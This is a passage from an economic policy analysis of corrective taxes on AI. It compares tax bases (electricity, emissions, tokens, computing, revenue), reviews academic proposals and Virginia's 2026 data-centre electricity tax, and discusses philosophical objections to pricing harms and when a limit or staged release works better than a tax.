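No comparable account exists for cultural variety or human skill. An account of skill would have to regularly record how well people work without AI, how much they use it, and how well a similar group that doesn't use it performs. The OECD's survey of adult skills tests literacy and numeracy in many countries, but only about once a decade, and it wasn't designed to isolate the effects of AI. Employers could also record how many juniors they train and how often staff practise without AI.

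To measure cultural costs, someone would have to collect random samples of stories, news, songs and other work every year, including work from before 2022, and note which pieces AI helped to write. They would need to compare texts of similar length and judge ideas and viewpoints separately from style. AI companies could report how varied their models' answers are to a fixed set of requests, but this would miss what people do with the answers. It also wouldn't produce a total to divide by the number of queries, as an electricity meter does.

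## What a tax on AI could be charged on

A government could tax AI by the kilowatt-hour of electricity, the tonne of carbon dioxide, the gallon of water, the hour of computing, the token or the dollar of revenue. What a tax is charged on is called its tax base. For a corrective tax, economists generally follow the targeting principle, which is to tax the harm itself so that the only way to pay less is to do less harm. If the harm can't be measured, the principle is to tax its closest measurable cause.

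### Two providers that sell the same number of tokens

Suppose two AI providers each sell 100 million tokens. The first uses 100 kilowatt-hours of fairly clean electricity, which does 2 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour. The second has older chips, so it uses 300 kilowatt-hours, and its grid is dirtier, so each kilowatt-hour does 12 cents of damage. The damage comes to $2 for the first provider and $36 for the second. Both perform the same number of calculations, but the first charges $5 per million tokens and the second charges $1.

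A government could raise $38, the total damage, in several ways:

| Tax base | Clean provider pays | Dirty provider pays | Dirty provider saves by halving its electricity use | Dirty provider saves by moving to the clean grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $19.00 | $19.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculations | $19.00 | $19.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Revenue | $31.67 | $6.33 | $0 | $0 |
| Electricity | $9.50 | $28.50 | $14.25 | $0 |
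| Damage | $2.00 | $36.00 | $18.00 | $30.00 |

Halving the dirty provider's electricity use would prevent $18 of harm to other people, and moving the provider to the clean grid would prevent $30. Only the tax on damage would lower the provider's bill by the same amounts. If new chips halved its electricity use at a net cost of $16, they would be worth buying because they would prevent $18 of harm. But under the electricity tax the provider would save only $14.25, so it would probably keep the old chips. The token tax gives neither provider a reason to pollute less per token. Under the revenue tax, the clean provider pays five times as much as the dirty one.

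### What each tax would change and miss

A tax on emissions targets the harm from pollution most directly. It gives companies a reason to buy efficient chips, fit filters to gas turbines and choose cleaner grids. It does nothing about scarce water or idle power lines. The tax is simplest to collect at the power plant, because charging the data centre requires estimating which plants supplied it.

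A tax on electricity needs only a meter. In 2024, the economists Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed charging data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that such a tax penalises data centres that run on clean energy. That is a good objection to a single rate, but varying the rate by region and hour would make a tax on grid power a reasonable substitute for one on emissions. Data centres that generate their own power would still have to pay a separate charge on their exhaust.

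Reserved capacity, which large-load tariffs already use as a basis for charges, is a better base for covering grid costs. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing reserved capacity would encourage companies to make their demand more predictable.

A tax on water would have to vary by river basin and season, and apply only to water that evaporates. A tax on drinking water alone would encourage data centres to use recycled water, but it would not pay for the capacity a town needs to meet peak demand.

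A tax on computing could be charged on purchases of cloud computing. Unlike a tax on tokens sold, it would cover training as well as queries. But companies that use their own data centres would not pay it, which would give other companies a reason to build their own. Faivre and Cen note that internal use has no price, so the government could tax it only per unit, such as per hour of server time. An hourly charge can increase pollution by favouring faster chips that use more electricity. If a new chip works twice as fast but draws three times as much power, it halves the tax on a job and raises the job's electricity use by half.

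Tokens are easy to count because providers already bill for them. A token tax would encourage shorter answers and fewer queries, but it would charge the same for a small model as for a large one that uses ten times the electricity. Developers also decide how their models split text into tokens, so a company could cut its tax by making tokens longer. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarises a related objection by David Friedman to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban. Mandarin text can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and text in some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many. These ratios depend on the model, but a flat token tax could fall most heavily on speakers of small languages, which would work against the aim of protecting cultural variety.

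Revenue is the easiest base to find in a company's accounts. But a revenue tax would mostly miss free services and fall lightly on cheap ones however much they pollute. Companies also bundle AI with other products. If a $30 office subscription includes a chatbot, the seller will have a strong motive to say that only $1 of the price is for the chatbot.

### Faivre and Cen on matching taxes to harms

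Faivre and Cen give the broadest account so far of how AI taxes might match particular harms. They list eight kinds of potential external cost: higher electricity and water bills, lost jobs, emissions and electronic waste, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. The list has no separate item for the loss of cultural variety or human skill. Faivre and Cen count more things as external costs than the five conditions allow. For example, they treat a rise in household power bills as strong evidence of an external cost, although part of the rise may be a transfer to power producers.

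A tax on AI can correct harmful behaviour, redistribute gains and losses, or pay for regulators. Fees on tobacco companies, for example, help to fund American tobacco regulation. Paying for AI regulators wouldn't require a large tax. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year, and a 1% tax on $1 billion of revenue would raise that much.

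These purposes call for different tax bases. Faivre and Cen argue that the case for a tax as a correction is stronger the closer its base is to the harmful activity, while a base closer to profits or revenue is better suited to redistributing money or funding regulators. This rule is useful because many arguments for AI taxes start from a harm and end with a tax on profits, which does little to reduce that harm.

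For data centres, they compare taxes on tokens, on purchases of computing, and on electricity and water. They think a tax on electricity and water would have the widest coverage, since it reaches training, queries and companies' own sites. They consider it a disadvantage that the data centre's operator pays this tax, rather than the AI developers and users who create the demand. That seems a minor problem if the operator can pass on the cost, and an advantage if the operator is the one who can choose cleaner power.

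For lost jobs, they focus on payroll taxes, which a firm stops paying when it replaces a person with AI. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it, including $15 of payroll tax, and $90 if AI does it. The firm saves $10 by switching. But if the person was willing to do the task for $85 and finds no other work, the government loses $15 and society is $5 worse off. Either a $15 tax on the AI or removing the payroll tax would correct the firm's choice. If the person quickly finds a similar job, the switch is worthwhile and needs no correction.

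Faivre and Cen think a payroll tax on AI is the most natural fit in principle, but it is hard to say what an AI "worker" earns. Profits are easier to measure but only loosely connected to lost jobs. A tax on firms' use of AI is more closely connected to lost jobs, but it also falls on firms whose staff use AI to do their own jobs better.

They suggest taxes on unusually high profits for two other problems, the concentration of the AI industry and the risks from very large models. Such taxes would take money from the companies that gain most, but a careful developer and a reckless one with the same profits would pay the same.

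Small differences in a tax's design can also have large effects. For example, a government might tax AI companies that train on creative work and give credits to those that compensate creators. A credit based on the total amount paid may lead a company to sign a few large deals with publishers, while one based on the number of creators paid may lead it to send very small payments to many people.

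Faivre and Cen also warn about double counting. Under the third of the five conditions, an AI tax should cover only the environmental harm that existing green taxes don't. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing both tokens and data centres so that firms can't avoid the token tax by building their own systems, but a company that buys tokens will then pay twice for the same pollution unless the government credits one tax against the other.

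They do not recommend any single tax, but they think the best case is for narrow taxes aimed at specific harms.

### A carbon tax and a permit scheme for AI

*Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution* (Jiang, 2026, Saint Louis University Law Journal Online) makes the simplest corrective proposal, a uniform, carbon-based tax on AI. Jiang chooses carbon on the grounds that it is one of the easiest of AI's external costs to measure, and argues that a well-designed tax would not deter AI development. That is plausible, because a charge equal to the pollution damage would barely change the price of a typical query.

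A carbon tax that also covered steelworks would cut emissions more cheaply than one on AI alone, so an AI-only tax makes sense mainly if a general carbon tax can't pass. Even then, a uniform rate would overcharge data centres in places such as California that already require carbon permits.

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits instead. Their scheme would cover companies that do more than a set amount of computing, and only the computing that answers users' requests. They exempt training because they fear that a cap on it would harm research. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the government would give the permits away, and companies could save them for later years.

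The number of permits a company receives is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is how much computing it does, *B* is a benchmark for the power that a unit of computing should need, and *C* is an adjustment that the government can lower for companies that use fossil fuels, for example. A company that beats the benchmark has permits to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi show in a simple model that companies would do less computing under the scheme. More computing improves a model's answers, but by less and less. If *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the price of the permit for it and *k* describes how quickly the improvement tails off, the amount a company chooses falls from

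(*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, computing falls by half. A tax of *b* on each unit of computing would have the same effect, because only the higher cost of computing matters in the model.

The model also assumes that a company's permits don't depend on how much computing it does, whereas in the proposed scheme they do. This makes a big difference. Say a company does 100 units of computing with 100 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the benchmark gives it 0.9 permits per unit. It receives 90 permits and has to buy 10:

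| | Permits needed | Permits received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 90 | Buys 10 |
| Chips that use half the energy | 50 | 90 | Sells 40 |
| A smaller model that needs half the computing | 50 | 45 | Buys 5 |

Both changes save the same amount of electricity, but the efficient chips improve the company's position by 50 permits, while the smaller model improves it by only 5 once the government adjusts the allocation. The scheme also doesn't really cap anything, since companies that double their computing get twice as many permits unless the benchmark falls by half.

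Bornstein and Bedi hope that small companies and academics would earn money by selling permits. Some might, but large companies can usually afford the newest and most efficient chips, so they could easily become the sellers. A government that wants to limit pollution from data centres would do better to cap emissions, and it could still give some permits away in fixed amounts.

### Token taxes as a source of revenue

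The best-known proposal for a token tax has little to do with external costs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, are concerned that AI will reduce the income from taxes on work, which supply about three quarters of US federal tax revenue. The working paper behind their article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), derives the largest share of national output that a government could collect by taxing labour:

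(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital's share rises from one third to two thirds, the maximum revenue falls from 50% of output to 29%. All American taxes now come to about 25% of output. AI should make output grow, so revenue could fall as a share of output and still rise in dollars.

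Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments shift from taxing work to taxing consumption, and they see a token tax as one way to do that. It would apply to a consumer's chatbot but not to AI that a business uses in manufacturing or research. They want this exemption because taxes on businesses' inputs build up along a supply chain. Suppose a 10% tax applied to every sale of anything made with AI. A developer sells $50 of tokens to a software company, which sells a $100 product to an accountant, who charges a household $200. The three taxes would total $35, compared with $20 if only the household's purchase were taxed. The software company could also avoid the $5 tax on its tokens by merging with the developer, even if the merger had no other benefit.

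For similar reasons, they oppose taxing computing power during the current stage of AI's development. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

Exempting businesses is sound for a tax meant to raise money, but it makes no sense for one meant to correct pollution, because a law firm's query does as much damage as the same query from a teenager. The exemption would also cover most of the use that AI companies now bill by the token, leaving mainly subscriptions and free services to be taxed. Providers of those services would still have a reason to limit use, but few consumers would pay more for each additional query.

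*Position* (2026) also supports token taxes as a response to AI's economic risks, and proposes a three-stage audit to enforce them. An electricity tax would need much less new administration, because utilities already bill their customers.

Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to make an activity worthwhile. If a company would have built a model for a $1 billion profit and earns $5 billion, the government can in principle tax the other $4 billion without changing the company's decision. Possible sources of rent in AI include unique datasets and monopoly profits. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

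### Virginia's tax on data centre electricity

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other market in the world, has adopted what seems to be the first American tax of this kind. Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use from July 1, 2026, until the end of June 2028, including power they generate themselves. It doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, but it excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. On June 30, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the budget that contains the tax, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

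The state can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund anything above that, less administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. The Virginia General Assembly expected the tax to raise the full $600 million each year, which would require data centres to use about 54.5 TWh of electricity. If they used 73 TWh, they would pay about $800 million and get back $200 million. The effective rate would then fall to about 0.8 cents per kWh, whereas the rate of a corrective tax should not fall as total use rises.

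The tax has other features of a revenue measure. Its rate is about a ninth of Muller's damage estimate of 9.8 cents. An operator that runs its own solar panels pays the same rate as one that burns gas. The money goes into the state's general fund.

State officials told a Senate committee in October that they had collected about $26 million from the tax for July and August, when they should have collected about $100 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

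Legislators had considered other designs that took more account of pollution. The state Senate proposed a fee on backup generators, most of which run on diesel. WYDaily's *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption* (2026) gives rates of $45 per kilowatt for the dirtiest models and $35 for the cleanest, which would have given operators a modest reason to buy cleaner ones. But the fee was based on permitted capacity, so it would have been the same for a generator that ran for one hour as for one that ran for 500. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that the Senate expected the fee to raise $1.2 billion in its first full fiscal year. A construction union warned that the fee could harm the data center industry as much as ending its tax break would.

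The House of Delegates had earlier proposed keeping that tax break only for data centres that met environmental conditions. According to DLA Piper (2026), data centres would have had to remove on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide, other than backup generators, by July 2027, and meet clean energy targets ten years before the utility Dominion Energy does. These conditions target the environmental harm more directly than a flat electricity tax does, but a company gains nothing by exceeding them.

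Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax* reports that stricter environmental standards mostly failed, but a new law requires new data centres to use cleaner backup generators.

### Tax breaks and national proposals

Virginia taxes data centres' electricity but exempts their equipment from sales tax. To qualify for the exemption, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 well-paid jobs (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). It runs until 2035, and operators that invest more can extend it to 2040 or 2050.

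Bloomberg Law puts the value of the exemption at nearly $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than three times what the new tax can raise. Uptime Institute cautions against comparing the two figures too directly, because the exemption's value includes local taxes, varies from year to year and is based on companies' own reports.

A data centre can save more from the exemption than the electricity tax costs it. Operators bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in 2025, and the exemption saved them about 6% of that. Suppose an AI data centre buys $3 billion of equipment every five years and uses 800 million kilowatt-hours a year. Over five years, the exemption would save it $180 million, and the electricity tax, if Virginia kept it that long, would cost $44 million. The operator would have a net gain of $136 million and a stronger reason to buy more chips than to save power.

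Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning supports the exemption, because it implies that states shouldn't charge sales tax on any business equipment. But exempting only large data centres gives them an advantage over businesses that pay the tax. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state recovers about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue it gives up, through extra economic activity. On that basis, the $929 million that data centres saved in 2023 cost the state about $480 million net. A legislative committee is due to report on the exemption by December 15, 2026.

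If a state wants less pollution from data centres, withdrawing a tax break may be simpler than adding a tax. But it would discourage building throughout the state without favouring cleaner sites. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

Most of the national proposals described here would redistribute money. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. A one-time tax doesn't depend on how much anyone uses AI afterwards, so it can't make the price of later queries include their environmental, cultural or skill costs. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology companies contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account,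 which is the closest of the three to a corrective tax.

### Companies that move to avoid the tax

A state that taxes data centres may drive them, and their pollution, to another state. If only Oregon charged for the damage, an operator that moved to Iowa would escape the tax and, by Muller's estimates, more than double the harm.

How likely this is depends on the rate and on what other places do. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the technology industry long defended its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave. But other states have begun to consider restrictions or moratoriums, and Democrats in the Virginia Senate bet that this gave them more leverage. They were probably right about a tax of 1.1 cents, which would cost the data centre in the example $8.8 million a year. At 9.8 cents, the tax would cost it $78 million a year, and new projects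 might well go elsewhere.

Companies couldn't avoid a national tax by moving their data centres to another state, but they could by moving them abroad. A government could instead tax AI services where the customer lives, which a provider can't easily change. It would then have to find out how much pollution a data centre in another country causes. One solution is to assume a fairly high figure and charge less to any provider that can document a lower one.

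### Who pays and who can respond

Many companies rent space in someone else's data centre and install their own servers. Virginia's law taxes whoever holds the account with the electric utility, and that may be the landlord. Tenants have a reason to choose efficient servers if the landlord passes on the tax according to each tenant's meter, but almost none if the landlord spreads it evenly over the rent.

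Faivre and Cen are also concerned that large firms will pass a tax on to small software companies and poorer users. A pollution tax would cost too little to matter much to someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. A token tax set high enough to replace lost payroll taxes would matter more. The government could use some of the revenue to compensate poorer households without removing the incentive to pollute less.

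A government that relies on the revenue can also come to want more of what it taxes. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, reports that Virginia's tax is helping to reduce premiums for 200,000 people, which could give the state a reason to want more data centres.

### What counts as AI

Many services combine AI with ordinary software, so a tax on AI alone could lead to disputes over definitions. People could disagree about whether a search engine that adds an AI summary is an AI service, or whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a developer. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could tax all the data centre use of any firm that markets itself as selling AI. Companies would be less likely to exaggerate their use of AI, but they could avoid the tax by rewriting their advertisements. A payroll company that advertised an AI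 chatbot might also have to pay tax on the data centre use of its ordinary payroll software.

For pollution, water and grid costs, a government can avoid having to define AI by taxing all data centres, as Virginia does. A kilowatt-hour does the same damage whatever the computer is doing with it. The government needs to define AI only to tax harms that other computing doesn't cause, such as less varied writing or a loss of skill, and nobody knows what the rate for those should be.

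### Providers with market power

A corrective tax can make matters worse when a company with few rivals already charges well above its costs, as James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). If an AI provider charges 1.6 cents for a query that costs 1 cent to run and causes 0.003 cents of pollution damage, the price already exceeds the social cost by almost 0.6 cents. A tax that raised the price further would discourage queries that are worth more than their social cost.

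This is a strong argument against a token tax in a concentrated market, but a much weaker one against a tax on emissions. Suppose the provider can eliminate $30 of damage by spending $10 on cleaner power. An emissions tax gives it a reason to do so however many rivals it has, and the effect on the price of a query is tiny. Competition law is a better remedy for high prices than leaving pollution untaxed.

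## Benefits to others, and harms a price does not suit

Even a real external cost may not belong in the price of an AI service. AI also benefits people outside the sale, and those benefits might cancel out the charge. Some losses may be unsuited to pricing at all.

### Which benefits count

Demand for AI already reflects most of its benefits. If a chatbot saves a lawyer an hour, she considers that when deciding what to pay. In the worked example of the data centre and the town, the $9.50 that some buyers would pay for a job includes everything they expect to gain from it, so lowering the tax to reward that gain would count it twice. If competition forces the lawyer to cut her fees, her clients' gain is a transfer from her.

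Knowledge is hard to charge for. If a chemist uses AI to find a better catalyst and publishes the recipe, other laboratories can use it without paying her or the AI company. Pigou's reasoning implies that a subsidy should equal this marginal external benefit. But if a patent lets the inventor collect half of an idea's value, only the other half can justify a subsidy.

### A large total benefit and a positive charge

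Muller compares AI's share of pollution damage, $3.7 billion a year, with what AI might add to American GDP. The damage equals about 1% of the gain if AI raises GDP by 1%, 2.4% if it raises GDP by 0.5%, and 12% if it raises GDP by only 0.1%. He concludes that the damage appears very small relative to the possible benefits unless AI barely raises output.

The GDP gains are assumed, and AI's share of the damage may now be larger. But even three times the damage would equal only about 7% of a 0.5% gain in GDP. This is a good argument against banning AI to prevent its pollution.

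That total benefits exceed total harm is a poor argument against a charge, because the charge depends on the harm from one more unit. In the worked example with no tax, buyers gain $18,000 and the town loses $12,000, so the data centre is worth having. But the $2 tax raises the net gain from $6,000 to $8,000.

The same benefit can also come with much less pollution, because the electricity used to produce a useful answer need not come from coal. Muller finds that data centres in North Dakota cause $665 million of damage a year, more than five times what the state's data-processing industry adds to GDP. California accounts for 37% of that industry's national output but 2% of the damage. Part of the contrast may arise because companies in one state use computers in another. The GDP figures also leave out productivity gains in other industries.

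### Whether computing deserves a subsidy

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that the best tax on computing might be negative, meaning a subsidy. One reason is learning by doing. A company learns to make AI chips more cheaply as it makes more of them, and future users benefit without paying for that learning. The other reason is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, which leads to inventions in many industries. The chip maker doesn't collect the full value of those inventions, and the inventors' demand pays for chip improvements that also benefit others.

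Albrecht himself doubts parts of this argument. If Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, keeps most of what it learns, the learning isn't an external benefit. He distrusts arguments from externalities in general, because people can use them to assert that AI is wonderful or deadly. He also doesn't think anyone knows how to design the subsidy. He therefore concludes only that Pigou's reasoning doesn't clearly support a tax on computing.

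That is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for a charge on pollution. The benefits he describes come from making chips and inventing uses for them, while the harm comes from burning fuel, so a single rate on computing can't be right for both.

Suppose a job costs $4 to run on gas power, which does $2 of harm, or $5 on clean power, which does none. A research job also creates $4 of knowledge that others use for free. The last three columns show what each job is worth to society after all costs:

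| Job | Worth to its buyer | No policy | $2 pollution charge | Charge and $4 research subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $9.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Research | $2.00 | Not done | Not done | $1.00 |
| Routine | $9.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Routine | $4.50 | −$1.50 | Not done | Not done |
| Total | | $8.50 | $12.00 | $13.00 |

On average, these jobs create $2 of knowledge and would do $2 of harm on gas power. Someone who netted the two would set no tax and get $8.50. The pollution charge makes the provider switch to clean power, which raises the price to $5 and stops the wasteful routine job. The subsidy then makes the second research job affordable.

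In practice, companies would label a lot of routine work as research. Grants for published results would avoid some of this mislabelling and pay for knowledge that others can use. If a government can't subsidise research, a pollution charge will discourage only a little of it, because the charge barely changes the price of a typical query.

### Goods that money may misdescribe

Some philosophers object to pricing certain things at all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), argues that a commitment to freedom supports stricter limits on markets. A course handout, Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

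1. People value things in different ways. For example, someone might use a hammer, admire a poem and respect a colleague, and these are not larger and smaller amounts of the same attitude.
2. Markets suit some ways of valuing things and not others.
3. When a market distributes certain goods, it can become impossible to value them in other ways.
4. Freedom means having a wide range of significant options for expressing different values.
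5. Limiting markets can therefore make people freer.

The third premise needs evidence for each good. People have sold poems for centuries and still admire them.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) distinguishes goods that are destroyed by being bought from goods that money can buy but perhaps shouldn't. Paying someone to be your friend doesn't make them one, but a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so objections to selling kidneys need another basis. Sandel offers two. The fairness objection is that a desperately poor seller may not be choosing freely. The corruption objection is that buying and selling can drive out attitudes worth keeping, as putting a price on children would erode the norm that parents love them unconditionally. If the corruption objection is right, a trade can do damage even when everyone agrees to it and efficiency improves, so economists can't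 recommend a market without first judging which attitudes are worth protecting.

The Rumpus' *What Isn't for Sale* (2012) quotes Sandel's list of goods whose value people must settle before deciding where markets belong. The list includes education, nature and art, which correspond closely to the skill, pollution and cultural costs of AI.

The philosopher Debra Satz replies in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that a price need not express what a thing is worth. A religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its value, and markets let people trade even when they disagree about value. She adds that a sale being in poor taste is rarely a reason to forbid it, and that fairness may matter more. In Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, the economist Herbert Gintis cites experiments in small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers. The societies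 that traded regularly with larger surrounding groups were more strongly motivated by fairness. This is a correlation, so fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade, but it counts against the idea that markets generally corrode morals.

One objection to a charge on AI is that it might turn a wrong into something people may do for a fee, even though it wouldn't put culture or skill up for sale. Sandel made this objection to pollution permits in a 1997 newspaper essay, *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*. He argued that a fine expresses the community's judgment that the polluter did wrong, while a fee makes pollution one more business expense.

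This objection seems weak for ordinary pollution from power plants. Most people accept some pollution in return for electricity, and a charge reduces it whether or not anyone is blamed. The objection is stronger for losses that money can't repair. If AI helped drive a small language out of use, a company's $1 million payment for the damage would not restore the language. Paying writers to work in that language avoids this problem, because the money helps keep it in use.

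Skill is a mixed case. Adults may drop a skill they don't want, and Satz's point about poor taste supports leaving them alone. But schools usually decide what pupils should learn and then set rules. A school that wants pupils to learn to write essays doesn't charge them for each one a machine writes. A hospital would be wrong to treat a fee as permission to let its surgeons get out of practice, since its patients rely on their skills. Both examples support requiring practice rather than charging a price.

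### A fine that increased lateness

A price can also change how people see an obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped it without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week:

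| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. That would support Sandel's corruption objection. The other is that parents had feared an unknown penalty for repeated lateness, perhaps even losing their place, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either explanation. They also expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

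*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a follow-up that tracked individual families, found a similar increase in lateness. The increase was largest among the families who had been late most often before the fine.

A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced fines at its 32 after-school centres. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. The comparison covers one town before and after the change, so other things may have contributed to the fall. In surveys about a fine like the one in Haifa, people mostly say they would be late less often, though this is weaker evidence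 than what parents actually did.

A pollution charge on data centres is unlikely to backfire in this way, because operators already treat electricity as a business expense and most users would never see the charge. A company that buys clean power to protect its reputation might stop once it pays a tax. A tax on emissions avoids most of that risk, because the company pays less if its power is clean, but a flat tax on electricity doesn't.

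A visible charge meant to protect skill or culture is riskier. Students who feel uneasy about handing in a chatbot's essay might no longer feel uneasy once they have paid a small "learning fee". The logic-puzzle experiment, in which people asked for less help when it cost more, doesn't settle this, because the participants had no reason to feel guilty about asking.

### When a limit beats a tax

Economists have their own reasons for sometimes preferring a limit to a price. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better when a government is unsure how much it costs firms to cut pollution and has to choose either one fixed tax rate or one fixed limit. In terms of pollution, the expected advantage of the tax is approximately

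σ²(c − d) / (2c²),

where *c* is how fast the cost of cutting another tonne rises with each tonne cut, *d* is how fast the harm from another tonne rises with each tonne emitted, and *σ²* measures how wrong the government may be about the cost. The tax is better if *c* is larger than *d*, and the limit is better if *d* is larger.

Say the cost of cutting a tonne turns out to be $10 higher or lower than the government expected. The table shows how much each policy loses compared with the best possible outcome:

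| | Loss with a tax | Loss with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises by $2 a tonne, harm by 50 cents | $1.25 | $20 |
| Cost rises by 50 cents a tonne, harm by $2 | $320 | $20 |

Under the tax, emissions are one tonne off the best level in the first row and 16 tonnes off in the second. In the second row, a small mistake in the tax rate changes firms' emissions a lot, and each extra tonne does much more harm than the last.

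Carbon dioxide resembles the case in the first row. One year's emissions barely change the total in the atmosphere, so each tonne does about the same harm. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that for greenhouse gases a price yields several times the expected net benefit of a limit. Permits that companies can save for later years may narrow or reverse that advantage.

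Local harms are more likely to have thresholds. Weitzman gives the example of a river about to become unfit for swimming. A power grid close to a blackout also has a threshold, as does the model of knowledge collapse, although a regulator would have to know roughly where the model's tipping point is. Weitzman also finds that having many independent polluters favours a tax, because those who can cut pollution cheaply will cut more.

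Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that the result depends on the tax rate being fixed, and that a government can instead charge a rate that rises with the harm. In the second row of the table, a single polluter facing such a rate would choose the best level whatever its costs turned out to be, so the $320 loss would disappear. They reach the same conclusion when the harm is uncertain, because a tax equal to the expected harm still does better than a limit. They point out that a limit is an extreme kind of tax, with a rate of zero up to some quantity and a prohibitive rate above it.

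Weitzman chose fixed rates and limits because they are simple and common. A rising schedule is also harder to use when many firms pollute the same air, since the right rate depends on total emissions and no firm knows the total in advance. But it could work well for one large data centre beside a small river. Electricity prices that jump during shortages work in much the same way.

### Developers who disagree about the risk

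A corrective tax relies on the people who pay it responding as the government expects. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a tax can fail when nobody knows how harmful a new AI system is and its developer is more optimistic than the regulator. They consider harms such as fraud, political polarisation and help with weapons.

Suppose a developer would earn $10 million from a new system. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it will do $200 million of harm, an expected cost of $20 million, while the developer thinks the chance is 1%. If the government taxes only harm that happens, the developer expects to pay $2 million, so it releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $10 million on average. The tax works even less well if the developer could go bankrupt before paying $200 million.

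A tax of $20 million before release would stop this developer. The trouble is that it would also be useful to learn who is right, by letting a limited number of people try the system first. In the model, the best number of test users depends on Λ, the expected future gain from what the test reveals divided by the net cost of letting one more person use the system now. Up to the size at which a test is sure to be informative, the number is proportional to

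Λ^(1/(1 − α)),

where *α*, a number below 1, describes how much a larger test improves the chance of learning something. If *α* is 0.5, a developer whose optimism makes Λ seem 50% higher runs a test 2.25 times as large.

The right tax on test users would therefore differ between developers. The regulator can't see what developers believe, and asking them doesn't help, because they would pay less if they claimed to be worried. A single rate would leave some tests too large and others too small.

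Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first allows either full release or only a test with a capped number of users. After the test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. If a release can't be reversed, the rule reduces to approving or forbidding the system at the start. The same approach works when users ignore harm that AI does to them, such as weaker memory from relying on it.

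More than 50 financial regulators already do something similar by letting firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 partly to learn about its risks. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

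In their model, Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the two-stage rule will keep useful systems off the market. They also warn that large companies may shape the rules in their own favour.

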